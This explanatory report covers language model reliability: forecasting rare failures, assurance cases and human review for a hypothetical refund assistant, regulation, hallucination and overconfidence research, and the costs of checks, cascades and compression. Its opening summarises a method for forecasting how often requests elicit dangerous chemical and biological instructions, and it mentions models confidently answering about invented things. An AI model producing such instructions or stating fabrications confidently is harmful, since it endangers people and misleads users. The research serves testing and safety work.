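Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the related problem that a system in use will receive far more requests than its testers tried. Testers who run a request once and see no failure can't tell whether it never causes one or does so once in 1,000 runs. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and extrapolate from the highest values.

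Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for large n the following relationship is approximately a straight line:

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c + d ln n

Jones and colleagues fit c and d to the ten riskiest requests in a test. Suppose that Q(100) is 10⁻⁹ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁶. On this line, each tenfold increase in n shrinks the exponent by a third:

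| Number of requests | Forecast chance of failure on the riskiest request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 60 |

A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly produce no failures, but according to the forecast, a million requests will probably include one that produces a failure quite often.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared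 with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest ones.

The forecasts assume that requests in actual use come from the same source as the test requests, and that users don't adapt when an attempt fails. With errors this large, the forecasts are better for warning of a problem than for showing that a strict limit has been met.

### Limiting what a wrong output can do

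The refund assistant would probably exceed the retailer's limit on serious failures. Suppose orders over $1,000 account for one request in 1,000, and the assistant wrongly approves 2.5% of these requests, half its usual error rate. It would then fail seriously on one request in 40,000, or about seven or eight times in a test of 300,000 runs. More testing cannot lower this rate, but the retailer can change what happens after the assistant makes a mistake.

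The payment program can refuse any refund larger than the order's price, so a $40 order can never lead to a $4,000 refund. An employee can also review every refund over $1,000 before the money goes out, which takes at most ten checks a day, for $30. If the employee misses one in ten of the assistant's wrong approvals, the rate HSE assumes for operators responding to alarms, serious failures fall to one request in 400,000. This assumes that the employee is no more likely to miss a mistake on the kinds of requests the assistant tends to get wrong.

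Researchers at Princeton University write in their submission to NIST that ways to undo an agent's actions are especially important where no human reviews those actions first. The retailer could hold approved refunds for a day so a check that evening could still stop them. Limits like these work only for harms someone has foreseen. For example, the payment program's limit would not stop the assistant from emailing one customer's address to another customer.

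### An assurance case for the refund assistant

An assurance case supports the decision to release by stating a claim, explaining why it should hold, and giving evidence for each step. Waymo justifies releasing software with a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. The company divides the overall goal by type of hazard, sets acceptance criteria, and assesses the evidence before each release. Afterwards, it uses its crash statistics to check whether the process worked.

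The retailer's claim could be: "For the next three months, fewer than one request in 100,000 will result in a payment of more than $1,000 to a customer who was owed nothing." The argument has three steps:

| Step | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures can occur only on orders over $1,000 | A proof that the payment program never refunds more than the recorded price, plus checks of the price records | A wrong price in the records |
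| At most one request in 1,000 concerns such an order | A year of request logs, broken down by month | A sale of expensive products |
| The assistant and the employee together wrongly pay fewer than 1% of these requests | 300 past requests of this kind, with no wrong payments | An employee who becomes less careful, or customers who learn which stories work |

In the third step, 300 clean results give an upper bound of 1% by the rule of three. Multiplying that bound by the share of expensive orders (0.001) gives one in 100,000. The test costs about $1,815 with one employee reviewing each decision and a second establishing the correct one, compared with $915,000 for 300,000 checked runs. The first employee should not know which requests belong to the test, because people may take more care when they know they are being tested.

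The retailer should probably plan a larger test. If the assistant wrongly approves 2.5% of these requests and the employee misses a tenth of the mistakes, together they will wrongly pay 0.25% of the requests. They would have only a 47% chance of getting through 300 requests without a wrong payment. A test of 630 requests, about two months' worth, allows up to two wrong payments, so they would have a 79% chance of passing.

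A reviewer can use the written argument to see where to object. If expensive orders doubled during a December sale, the evidence would support only a weaker claim of one serious failure in 50,000. A named manager should decide whether to accept the remaining risk and withdraw the claim if the model, the refund policy or the review procedure changes. Monitoring after release can show whether the argument's three steps still hold.

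### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their use. In the instructions, developers must state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics they used. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance through backups or fail-safe plans. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but probably not the refund assistant. The rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for most listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

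NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) calls for organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and to document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which they developed it. Organisations decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. The Princeton researchers argue that the framework does not fully address failures that occur without an attacker. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and another, ISO/IEC 25059, lists qualities to assess, including correctness and robustness.

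Critics object that these documents list desirable properties but set no thresholds, so a company could choose a low standard and still comply. The usual reply is that no single threshold could suit every use. The Princeton researchers, for example, recommend stricter requirements for a chatbot that handles customers' money than for an internal research assistant.

The reply explains why a general law cannot specify a single error rate, but it does not justify releasing a particular system without one. The safety standard IEC 61508 ties the permitted probability of a failure to its consequences. The Princeton researchers want NIST to produce similar guidance for AI in fields such as healthcare and finance.

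A regulator can set a numerical threshold that nobody can test. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its strictest level, even though the standard acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Engineers often show instead that they followed recommended methods, but Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that users of the standard still disagreed on what this proves about a system's failure rate. A threshold is more useful when it comes with a test that a company could realistically fail.

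### How far outside checking has come

Outsiders can check self-driving cars more easily than most AI systems. US rules require companies to report crashes, including minor ones, and Waymo publishes its mileage and crash lists so that researchers can repeat its calculations. An outside auditor has also reviewed its remote assistance programme, in which people advise cars in confusing situations. Checking is still laborious, however. The IIHS researchers classified crashes from written descriptions, a method that *Rise of the machines* calls unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

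Audits of other AI systems often examine procedures more than results. A company can get outside certification to ISO/IEC 42001, but this covers how the company manages AI and sets no limit on how often the AI's outputs are wrong. Under the AI Act, developers of most listed high-risk systems can assess their own compliance. The Princeton researchers recommend bringing two aviation practices to AI: certification based on demonstrated reliability, and a shared system for reporting incidents. Shared reports would especially help with the rarest failures, because a fault that one retailer sees once in ten years could appear about once a month across 120 similar retailers.

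## Whether more capable models are more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that waiting for better models is enough to make AI reliable, which matters to a retailer that cannot afford to test for rare failures. Over 24 months of releases, the models in their study became much more accurate, but their overall reliability score, an average of consistency, predictability and robustness, rose only slightly. The same was true of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The score improved moderately on τ-bench's customer service tasks and barely at all on GAIA's open-ended ones, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

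### How large the gap is

The lowest-ranked agent on Princeton University's tracker has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability score of 0.69. The highest-ranked has 74.6% and 0.87. Accuracy rises by 58 points and reliability by only 18, but reliability had less room to rise. A fairer comparison is the share of the shortfall from a perfect score that the better agent removes:

accuracy: (74.6 − 16.7) / (100 − 16.7) = 70%

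reliability: (0.87 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69) = 58%

The gap is real, but much smaller than the raw figures suggest. The three parts of the reliability score differ widely:

| Score | Lowest-ranked agent | Highest-ranked agent | Shortfall removed | Correlation with accuracy, all 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 | 72% | 0.93 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 | 36% | 0.54 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 | 25% | 0.31 |
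| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 58% | 0.92 |

Most of the gain is in predictability, which is 1 minus the Brier score and so depends partly on accuracy. If an agent claimed 90% confidence on every task, raising its accuracy from 16.7% to 74.6% would be enough to raise its predictability from 0.32 to 0.79. The evidence that reliability lags is therefore stronger for consistency than for the overall score. Robustness was already close to its maximum, and a difference of 0.02 could be due to chance.

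Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. When they extended the trend in their first results as a straight line, it projected perfect reliability in three years. They reject that forecast because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. For example, if a score rises from 0.69 to 0.87 in two years, a straight line reaches 1.00 about 17 months later. If the gap between the score and 1.00 instead keeps shrinking by the same factor every two years, the score reaches 0.95 after two more years and 0.99 after about six.

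### Whether enough accuracy makes an agent reliable

Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that reliability follows from capability only when accuracy is perfect. They are answering the main objection to measuring reliability separately, which is that more capable agents will become reliable anyway. An agent that always succeeds is also consistent, and it can accurately report full confidence every time. They compare this to a perfect classifier, which is also perfectly fair because it makes no errors for any group. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and they expect this to continue because the field keeps designing harder benchmarks.

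It is still common for a model to succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others. This happened in 22.5% of model-task combinations on *Toolathlon*, an agent benchmark discussed in *Capable but Unreliable* (2026).

The reply understates how early accuracy starts to force consistency, however. If an agent succeeds on a share A of all its runs, its outcome consistency cannot be lower than

(2A − 1)²

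For a given accuracy, consistency is lowest when every task has the same chance of success. This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90%, 0.96 at 99% and 0.996 at 99.9%. A 99% accurate agent is therefore nearly consistent however its errors are spread, and it can be well calibrated by reporting 99% confidence on every task. This remains true for a retailer even when benchmarks get harder, because its refund requests stay about as hard as they were.

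Accuracy does not guarantee the other properties. At 99% accuracy, the refund assistant would make 100 wrong decisions a day. If it reported 99% confidence on every request, the retailer could not tell which decisions to check. An agent that is accurate on one set of requests may also fail when those requests are reworded. Whether capability is enough therefore depends on how many unpredictable errors an operator can accept. Rabanser and colleagues think unattended, high-stakes work requires 99.9% or more, and they do not think agents based on language models are on track to reach that level.

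### Larger models

In the Princeton study, larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust, and they broke fewer rules. But smaller models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more.

The way consistency is scored may explain part of this pattern. An agent that fails the same task every time counts as consistent, so by the formula above the minimum score is 0.44 at 16.7% accuracy but 0 at 50%. A model that improves from solving few tasks to solving half of them can therefore become less consistent before further improvement makes it more consistent. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency on the tracker, 0.55, has an accuracy of 50.3%.

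Larger models look more consistent on single questions. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed repeated answers by three families of open models to the hardest fifth of MMLU, a general knowledge test. In every family, the largest model gave differing answers less often than the smallest. The paper also tested 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models on 175 short, clear questions, asking each question 20 times. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. That test counts only clear contradictions, so it could miss subtler ones. Size helped less in the Princeton study, perhaps because agents take many steps and small early differences can grow.

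A larger model can also be less likely to decline questions it can't answer correctly. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, found that larger models of the time, which had more training to follow instructions, often gave wrong answers where earlier ones had avoided the question.

More recent models show no steady trend in either direction. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, asked models about plausible terms and events that do not exist. For example, Gemma 3 12B confidently placed an invented "Delta Air train crash" in North Tarrytown, New York. The table averages the share of questions that models answered instead of abstaining, over two sets of invented concepts and four kinds of question:

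| Model family | Size, in billions of parameters | Answered about invented concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 1.7 | 21% |
| Qwen 3 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen 3 | 8 | 9% |
| Qwen 3 | 14 | 7% |
| Qwen 3 | 32 | 18% |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 8% |
| Llama 3 | 70 | 22% |

The two Llama models come from different releases, so size may not be the only cause of the difference between them. Newer models were not always better, since the rate was 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 21% for its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some of the low rates probably reflect general caution, because the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

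### Longer reasoning and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of very capable AI will look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like industrial accidents. They split each model's errors into a part that repeats from run to run (bias) and a part that varies (variance), and calculated

random share = variance / (bias² + variance)

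The random share is 0 for the version of the refund assistant that always fails on gift-card orders and 1 for the version that fails at random.

Random shares were higher on questions that took more reasoning. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median had a higher random share, at about the same accuracy. Among Qwen3 models, the random share fell with size on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers concluded that greater scale alone is unlikely to eliminate random failures.

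Graham and colleagues dispute the result for model size. On multiple-choice questions, the random share is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. It can rise because repeated errors disappear, even if the model also varies less. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions many times:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
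|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same wrong answer every time | 40 | 5 |
| Accuracy on the other questions | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers per 100 | 52 | 14.5 |
| Answers that differ from the usual one, per 100 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Random share | 23% | 66% |

The stronger model is more accurate and less variable, yet the random share of its error is almost three times as high. Majority voting helps more when this share is high. In this example, it could remove about two-thirds of the stronger model's errors but under a quarter of the weaker one's. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers by o4-mini, the random part of its error shrank in proportion to the number of answers, and the repeated part did not change.

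The result for reasoning length has another possible explanation. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look justified than a short one. If so, the higher random share would come from the questions, not the models.

Giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy, and it slightly reduced the random share for every model tested except Claude Sonnet 4. So although a run that happens to be unusually long may be a sign that another run would give a different answer, there is little evidence that asking a model to reason for longer makes it more erratic.

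### Reasoning and factual errors

Researchers disagree about whether training a model to reason makes it hallucinate more. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports growing evidence that it does, but notes a debate over models that have been through a full sequence of later training. Jung and Gonen also found higher rates for reasoning models on their invented concepts. But more reasoning by the same model did not raise the rate. GPT-OSS 20B answered 49% of the questions at low effort and 36% at medium. These figures exclude runs that ended without an answer, and at medium effort the model often ran out of space while still reasoning.

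Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, reviewed 58 sources and found none showing that a single change, with everything else held equal, both improves a model's reasoning and makes it less factual. In one study of 12 pairs of models, all four models that learned from worked examples before reinforcement learning improved on both factual tests, while the three that had only reinforcement learning got worse on trivia. The training data and rewards also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Yu and colleagues consider the question unresolved, because a lack of well-controlled evidence does not rule out a trade-off.

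Many of the remaining errors concern facts the model can recall. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes an experiment in which a second model found the false statement in a failed chain of reasoning and turned it into a separate question. The original model answered that question correctly in nearly 70% of the hallucinated samples, though this figure could be too high because a single correct answer may be luck. Stronger models made fewer errors from missing knowledge but still made many about facts they could recall.

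*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that ask a model to choose between two candidates. When Claude chose wrongly in one set-up, it still answered separate questions about both candidates correctly 61% of the time, and it got both wrong at most 5.5% of the time. Teaching such a model more facts would probably prevent few of these errors, but checking each fact separately might catch more of them.

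Reasoning that contains a false statement is also less likely to lead to a correct answer. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found this by comparing up to 100 chains of reasoning for each question. The researchers did not insert the false statements themselves, so the result does not prove that those statements caused the wrong answers.

### Where reliability and capability conflict

Some ways of making a system more reliable also make it less capable. The simplest is abstention. When the refund assistant abstains from deciding the 20% of requests where its confidence is low, it makes fewer errors, but the share of all requests it decides correctly falls from 95% to 79%.

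Avoiding all false statements can also narrow what a model says. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, give the extreme example of a model that only writes "I am a language model", which never hallucinates but is useless. They study how far a system can avoid this narrowing when it learns only from valid examples. The system starts with a list of possible rules for what is valid, without the true one identified, and must produce new valid items.

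Suppose the items are whole numbers. The true rule may allow every whole number, including negative ones, or only those from some unknown cut-off upwards. After seeing examples as low as −5, a system can safely produce any number above −5, but −6 might be invalid. If the system never goes below its lowest example, it makes no errors, but it always leaves out infinitely many valid numbers if there is no cut-off. If it goes lower, it will be wrong whenever the cut-off is −5. More valid examples cannot show whether there is a cut-off, because a lower one could always come next.

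In 2024 Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any list of rules that can be numbered one by one, each allowing infinitely many items, some procedure eventually produces only valid new items. Their procedure does this by becoming more and more restrictive. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most such lists, no generator in a large class, which includes models that predict the next token, can both avoid invalid items and cover all the valid ones. Examples of invalid items remove this obstacle by excluding the rules that would allow them. The researchers suggest that human feedback after initial training could help in the same way.

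A less demanding kind of breadth is always possible. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) describes earlier work showing that if the valid items have a fixed ranking, for instance by importance, one procedure can eventually avoid all errors and still cover half of the valid items. No procedure can guarantee more, because whoever supplies the examples can reveal the other half first. But even when overall coverage is good, for some lists any system that eventually stops making errors may have to leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. For a language model, those regions could be whole topics or styles.

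Tolerating some errors does not always prevent this loss of breadth. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), for every combination of error rate and breadth there is a list of rules for which that combination is possible but no stricter one is. It is still unknown when a higher error rate allows more breadth. The theorems allow the examples to arrive in the least helpful order, and they do not show how much breadth a real model loses. The refund assistant needs only a few kinds of reply, so losing breadth matters less for it than for an assistant used for research or creative writing.

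Consistency can also reduce useful variety. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always takes the same steps is easier to audit but may be worse at getting around an unexpected obstacle. Training for consistency could also discourage models from exploring and so discovering better strategies. One of their more speculative ideas is to let agents explore during development and then have them follow a single plan once deployed.

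## What reliability costs

Extra runs, human checks and stronger models all cost money or time, and they are worth buying only if they prevent more damage than they cost. An operator can compare them by working out the expected cost of each case:

expected cost = running cost + checking cost + chance of an uncorrected error × damage

The table applies this to the refund assistant, which errs on 1% of the requests it is confident about and on 21% of the doubtful fifth. It gives the cost per request, at $0.05 a run, $3 a check and $40 a wrong decision, assuming in the first four rows that employees correct every error they review:

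| What employees review | Running | Checking | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.05 | $0 | $2.00 | $2.05 |
| Every request | $0.05 | $3.00 | $0 | $3.05 |
| A random fifth | $0.05 | $0.60 | $1.60 | $2.25 |
| The doubtful fifth | $0.05 | $0.60 | $0.32 | $0.97 |
| The doubtful fifth, catching 80% of errors | $0.05 | $0.60 | $0.66 | $1.31 |

Reviewing every request costs more than reviewing none, because each $3 check prevents only $2 of damage on average. Reviewing a random fifth also loses money, but less. Reviewing the doubtful fifth takes just as many checks but removes 420 of the 500 daily errors instead of 100. This saves the retailer about $10,800 a day compared with no review, or $7,400 if employees miss a fifth of the errors in the requests they check.

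How the options rank depends on the cost of a wrong decision. If that cost were more than $60, reviewing everything would be cheaper than reviewing nothing. Above $300, it would also be cheaper than reviewing only the doubtful fifth.

### When to refer a request

A check pays for itself if the damage it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

error probability × $40 > $3, so error probability > 7.5%

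The assistant should therefore decide a request itself only if it is at least 92.5% likely to be right. If employees catch 80% of errors, that threshold falls to 90.6%.

A single threshold is too crude when refund amounts vary. If a wrong refund costs the retailer its full value, the break-even error rate is 0.75% for a $400 refund and 30% for a $10 refund. An employee should therefore check $400 requests even when the assistant is confident, but not check $10 requests even when they are doubtful.

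The rule also requires the assistant's confidence to be calibrated. In the earlier example of disputed deliveries, the assistant reported 95% confidence but was right 77% of the time. It would keep these requests because its stated chance of error is 5%, although the true chance is 23%, three times the break-even level.

### The human cost of checking

At a wage of $36 an hour, $3 pays for five minutes of an employee's time. Reviewing all 10,000 requests would take 833 hours a day, the work of more than 100 full-time employees, while reviewing only the doubtful fifth would take about 21 employees. If employees can decide a request from scratch in five minutes, having them check every decision the assistant makes saves no labour, and the assistant still costs five cents a request.

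Checking saves time only where it is quicker than doing the work. If an employee redoes every wrong output from scratch, the condition is:

time to check < (1 − error rate) × time to do the work

If a report takes an hour to write and a model gets it right 80% of the time, using the model saves time on average only if checking its output takes less than 48 minutes.

The experts who audited agent benchmarks, described earlier, needed about 11 minutes for each run because they had to follow every step. A refund decision is shorter, but if the retailer's checks took as long, each would cost about $6.50, and reviewing the doubtful fifth would bring the cost per request to $1.66. That is still cheaper than no review, but much of the saving is lost. Grading 500 live decisions a day for monitoring adds another $0.15 per request.

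### Cost per correct result

Some failures cost nothing beyond the attempt, because someone notices them and tries again. For such work, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose a simpler measure:

cost per correct result = cost per attempt / success rate

A model that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds on 10% of attempts costs $1 per correct result on average, while one that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds on 90% costs about $0.56.

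Erol and colleagues compared ten models from 2024 and early 2025, assuming that a human expert would take over any problem where that was cheaper. On two-digit addition, which all the models did well, the small Llama-3.1-8B cost $0.000048 per correct answer and the reasoning model o1 cost about 400 times as much. On problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, a correct answer cost $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B but only $2.03 with o3-mini, another reasoning model, because the expert had to do most of the work when the small model was used.

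More recent models show the same effect. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 5 cost $2.03 a task and Claude Sonnet 5 cost $1.53, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that at lower effort settings Opus 5 could outperform Sonnet 5 for less money.

Majority voting brought no economic gain on any of the six tests that Erol and colleagues used, partly because they measured gain by the cost per correct result. Three votes cost three times as much as one, so they lower that cost only if they more than triple the success rate. The measure also leaves out the damage that errors cause. The refund assistant's cost per correct decision is $0.05/0.95, or 5.3 cents, which doesn't include the $2 of expected damage. When nobody catches the errors, the operator needs to count that damage too.

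*Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) uses a sum of this kind, with a penalty for each failure, to choose between two models. If they cost c₁ and c₂ a run and succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the dearer and more accurate second model is cheaper overall when

damage per error > (c₂ − c₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

Suppose a better model would decide 97% of refund requests correctly at $0.50 a run, compared with 95% at $0.05 for the cheaper model. By the formula, the better model is worth using if a wrong decision costs more than $0.45/0.02, or $22.50. A wrong decision costs the retailer $40, so the better model is cheaper overall, at $1.70 a request against $2.05, although each run costs ten times as much. Each percentage point cut from the error rate saves the retailer $0.40 a request in the cost of errors.

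A buyer who compares models on one run each could easily misjudge p₁ and p₂. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* ran the same coding agent three times with Luna, the weaker model, and the agent solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases.

### When extra runs pay

Four more runs cost the retailer $0.20 a request. At $40 an error, they must lower the error rate by at least half a percentage point to break even. Whether they do depends on the pattern of failures. If the assistant fails at random, a majority vote of five runs cuts the expected cost per request from $2.05 to $0.30. If it fails only on gift-card orders, the vote removes no errors and the cost rises to $2.25, whereas sending those orders to an employee would lower it to $0.20. The retailer could find out which remedy to use by running the $650 repeat test described earlier.

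### Cascades and routing

An operator can also save money by using a strong model only where a weak one is likely to fail. A router chooses a model before any model tries the task. A cascade runs a cheap model first and moves to a more expensive one if the answer is not good enough. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) also describes systems that do both.

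In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) tested both ideas on SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real software. They ran a 30-billion-parameter model and a 355-billion-parameter model once on each task, then used the records of 466 tasks to simulate each policy. In the cascade, the small model had up to two hours per task. If it ran out of time or its fix failed the tests, the large model started the task from the beginning. The router used human ratings of each task's difficulty to send only the hard tasks straight to the large model.

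| | Large model only | Cascade | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults fixed | 71.2% | 73.4% | 73.4% |
| GPU-hours | 2,585 | 2,160 | 2,122 |
| Saving | – | 16.4% | 17.9% |

The cascade saved 425 GPU-hours, 275 of them on faults that an engineer could fix within 15 minutes. The small model fixed 62% of these faults by itself, but only 2% of those that would take an engineer more than an hour. A workload of mostly hard tasks could therefore take more GPU-hours with a cascade than without one.

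The cascade could not have lost accuracy in this simulation, because it accepted a fix only if the fix passed the same benchmark tests that decided the final score. It therefore solved every task the large model had solved, plus about ten that only the small model had solved. A second attempt by the large model might have added as many.

Outside a benchmark, the checker makes mistakes. *Brick* (2026) tested a cascade in which a small classifier predicted whether each answer was right. The cascade's accuracy was 69.4%, against 75.0% for always using the strongest model. Paying for rejected answers raised its cost per question by about half, from $0.0028 to $0.0041. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that a checker that accepts most cheap answers saves the same amount whether or not those answers are good. It also notes that published savings can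 leave out the cost of the checker.

A router avoids the cost of failed first attempts, but it has to predict which attempts will fail. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses a probe to estimate, before a small model writes anything, whether it will succeed. On mathematics problems, one router using this method matched the 91.2% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort at a 17% lower cost.

Switching between models would save the retailer very little. Even if it cut running costs by 80%, or $0.04 a request, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the error rate would cancel the saving. Having an employee review only the doubtful fifth is also a cascade, with the employee as the last stage, and it saves more because the employee's time is the expensive part.

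### What compression changes

Compressing a model is another way to make each run cheaper. Quantization stores the model's parameters with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Either method can leave average accuracy almost unchanged while changing which questions the model answers correctly and how reliable its confidence is.

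*Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) measures the first effect with a flip rate, the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. As with reworded requests, flips in opposite directions cancel out in the average. If the refund assistant is right 95% of the time both before and after compression, its flip rate could still be as high as 10%. In that case, it would wrongly decide 500 requests a day that it used to decide correctly.

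Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, compressed four older open models to between 8 and 2 bits. Accuracy was nearly the same at 4 bits as at 8. At 2 bits it often fell, with the smallest model dropping from 62.8% to 54.2% on school science questions. Vicuna-7B scored 52% on a test of pronouns both uncompressed and at 6 bits, but 45% of its answers flipped between right and wrong, and it got only 29.4% of the questions right both times. This is an extreme case, because each question has two options and the model was barely better than guessing. Some models' scores also changed sharply between the uncompressed and 8-bit versions, where compression should matter least, so a difference in test set-up may have caused some of the flips.

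The effect of quantization on calibration varies. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which 4-bit compression raised calibration error. The largest changes were on questions where the original model was unsure, which is where operators rely most on the model's confidence. Other researchers corrected the error by recalibrating the compressed model. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found no uniform pattern, and Mistral models tended to be better calibrated with fewer bits.

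A distilled model can inherit its teacher's overconfidence. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) reports a teacher that averaged 74.5% confidence but 44.7% accuracy on algebra problems. Its student averaged 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. A student trained on a probe of the teacher's internal activations was less overconfident and more accurate, with 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy.

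*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes another source of overconfidence. In the training method it studies, the teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher is given extra information, such as a worked solution. The student learns to match the teacher's confidence without the information that justified it. On science questions, this training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1% and its average confidence from 90% to 97%. The gap between confidence and accuracy was already 59 points before the training and shrank to 48, so the training did not create the overconfidence but left most of it in place.

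To fix this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence figure in the training examples with the share of the student's own attempts that succeeded. Average confidence then fell to 38%, about 12 points below accuracy. With a second training method, confidence ended only 3 points too low.

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that developers should report what a student model has lost, including calibration and the ability to abstain, alongside the score it retains. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* found that researchers have largely not tested whether calibration carries over to smaller agents. A retailer that installs a compressed model should therefore repeat its paired comparison with the old model and reset its confidence threshold.

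### Reasoning effort and delay

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 43, 52, 55, 55 and 57 on the Intelligence Index, a combination of nine tests, from the lowest setting to the highest. The average task took 3.1 minutes at the lowest setting and 19.2 at the highest, and Artificial Analysis puts its cost at $1.42 and $6.24 respectively. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

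Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from the first step up. If each point meant one more task done correctly per hundred, which is only roughly true, going from the lowest setting to the highest would save money when a failed task costs more than about $34 ($4.82/0.14). The last step can be far worse value. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.1 at its second-highest setting, for $2.72 a task, and 66 at its highest, for $3.76. By the same calculation, the highest setting is worth the extra $1.04 a task only if a failure costs more than about $104.

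The gain from the highest reasoning setting may not be real. On a newer version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports a score of 50 at the second-highest setting and 49 at the highest. Extra reasoning also adds little when a question depends on recall. On the factual test AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis reports accuracy of 77%, 78% and 79% for the current Claude Fable 5.2 at its three highest settings.

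More reasoning effort sometimes lowers the total cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports on a test in which agents must work out how unfamiliar environments behave. With the standard software, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort for $38,166 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098, probably because better reasoning led to fewer wasted moves. Software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests helped more than extra effort did, raising the low-effort score to 98.0% and lowering the cost to $21,298.

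Prices per token are a poor guide to these costs because models differ in how many tokens they use. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* notes that Claude Opus 4.7 cost 30% to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same token prices. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* notes that speed per token is also misleading, because it doesn't reflect the longer wait for a wordy model's answer.

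Methods for improving reliability can also add delay. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the cascade saved 16.4% of GPU-hours but raised the average time per task from 41.6 to 84.5 minutes. That delay is acceptable for work left to run overnight, but not for a programmer waiting for the result. The runs in a majority vote can happen at the same time, so they add cost but little delay.

The retailer can also include delay in the cost of a referral. Suppose referred customers wait a day for an answer, one in 50 then stops shopping there, and each lost customer costs the retailer $100. Each referral then costs $5 instead of $3, and the break-even error probability rises from 7.5% to 12.5%.

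### Why further cuts in errors tend to cost more

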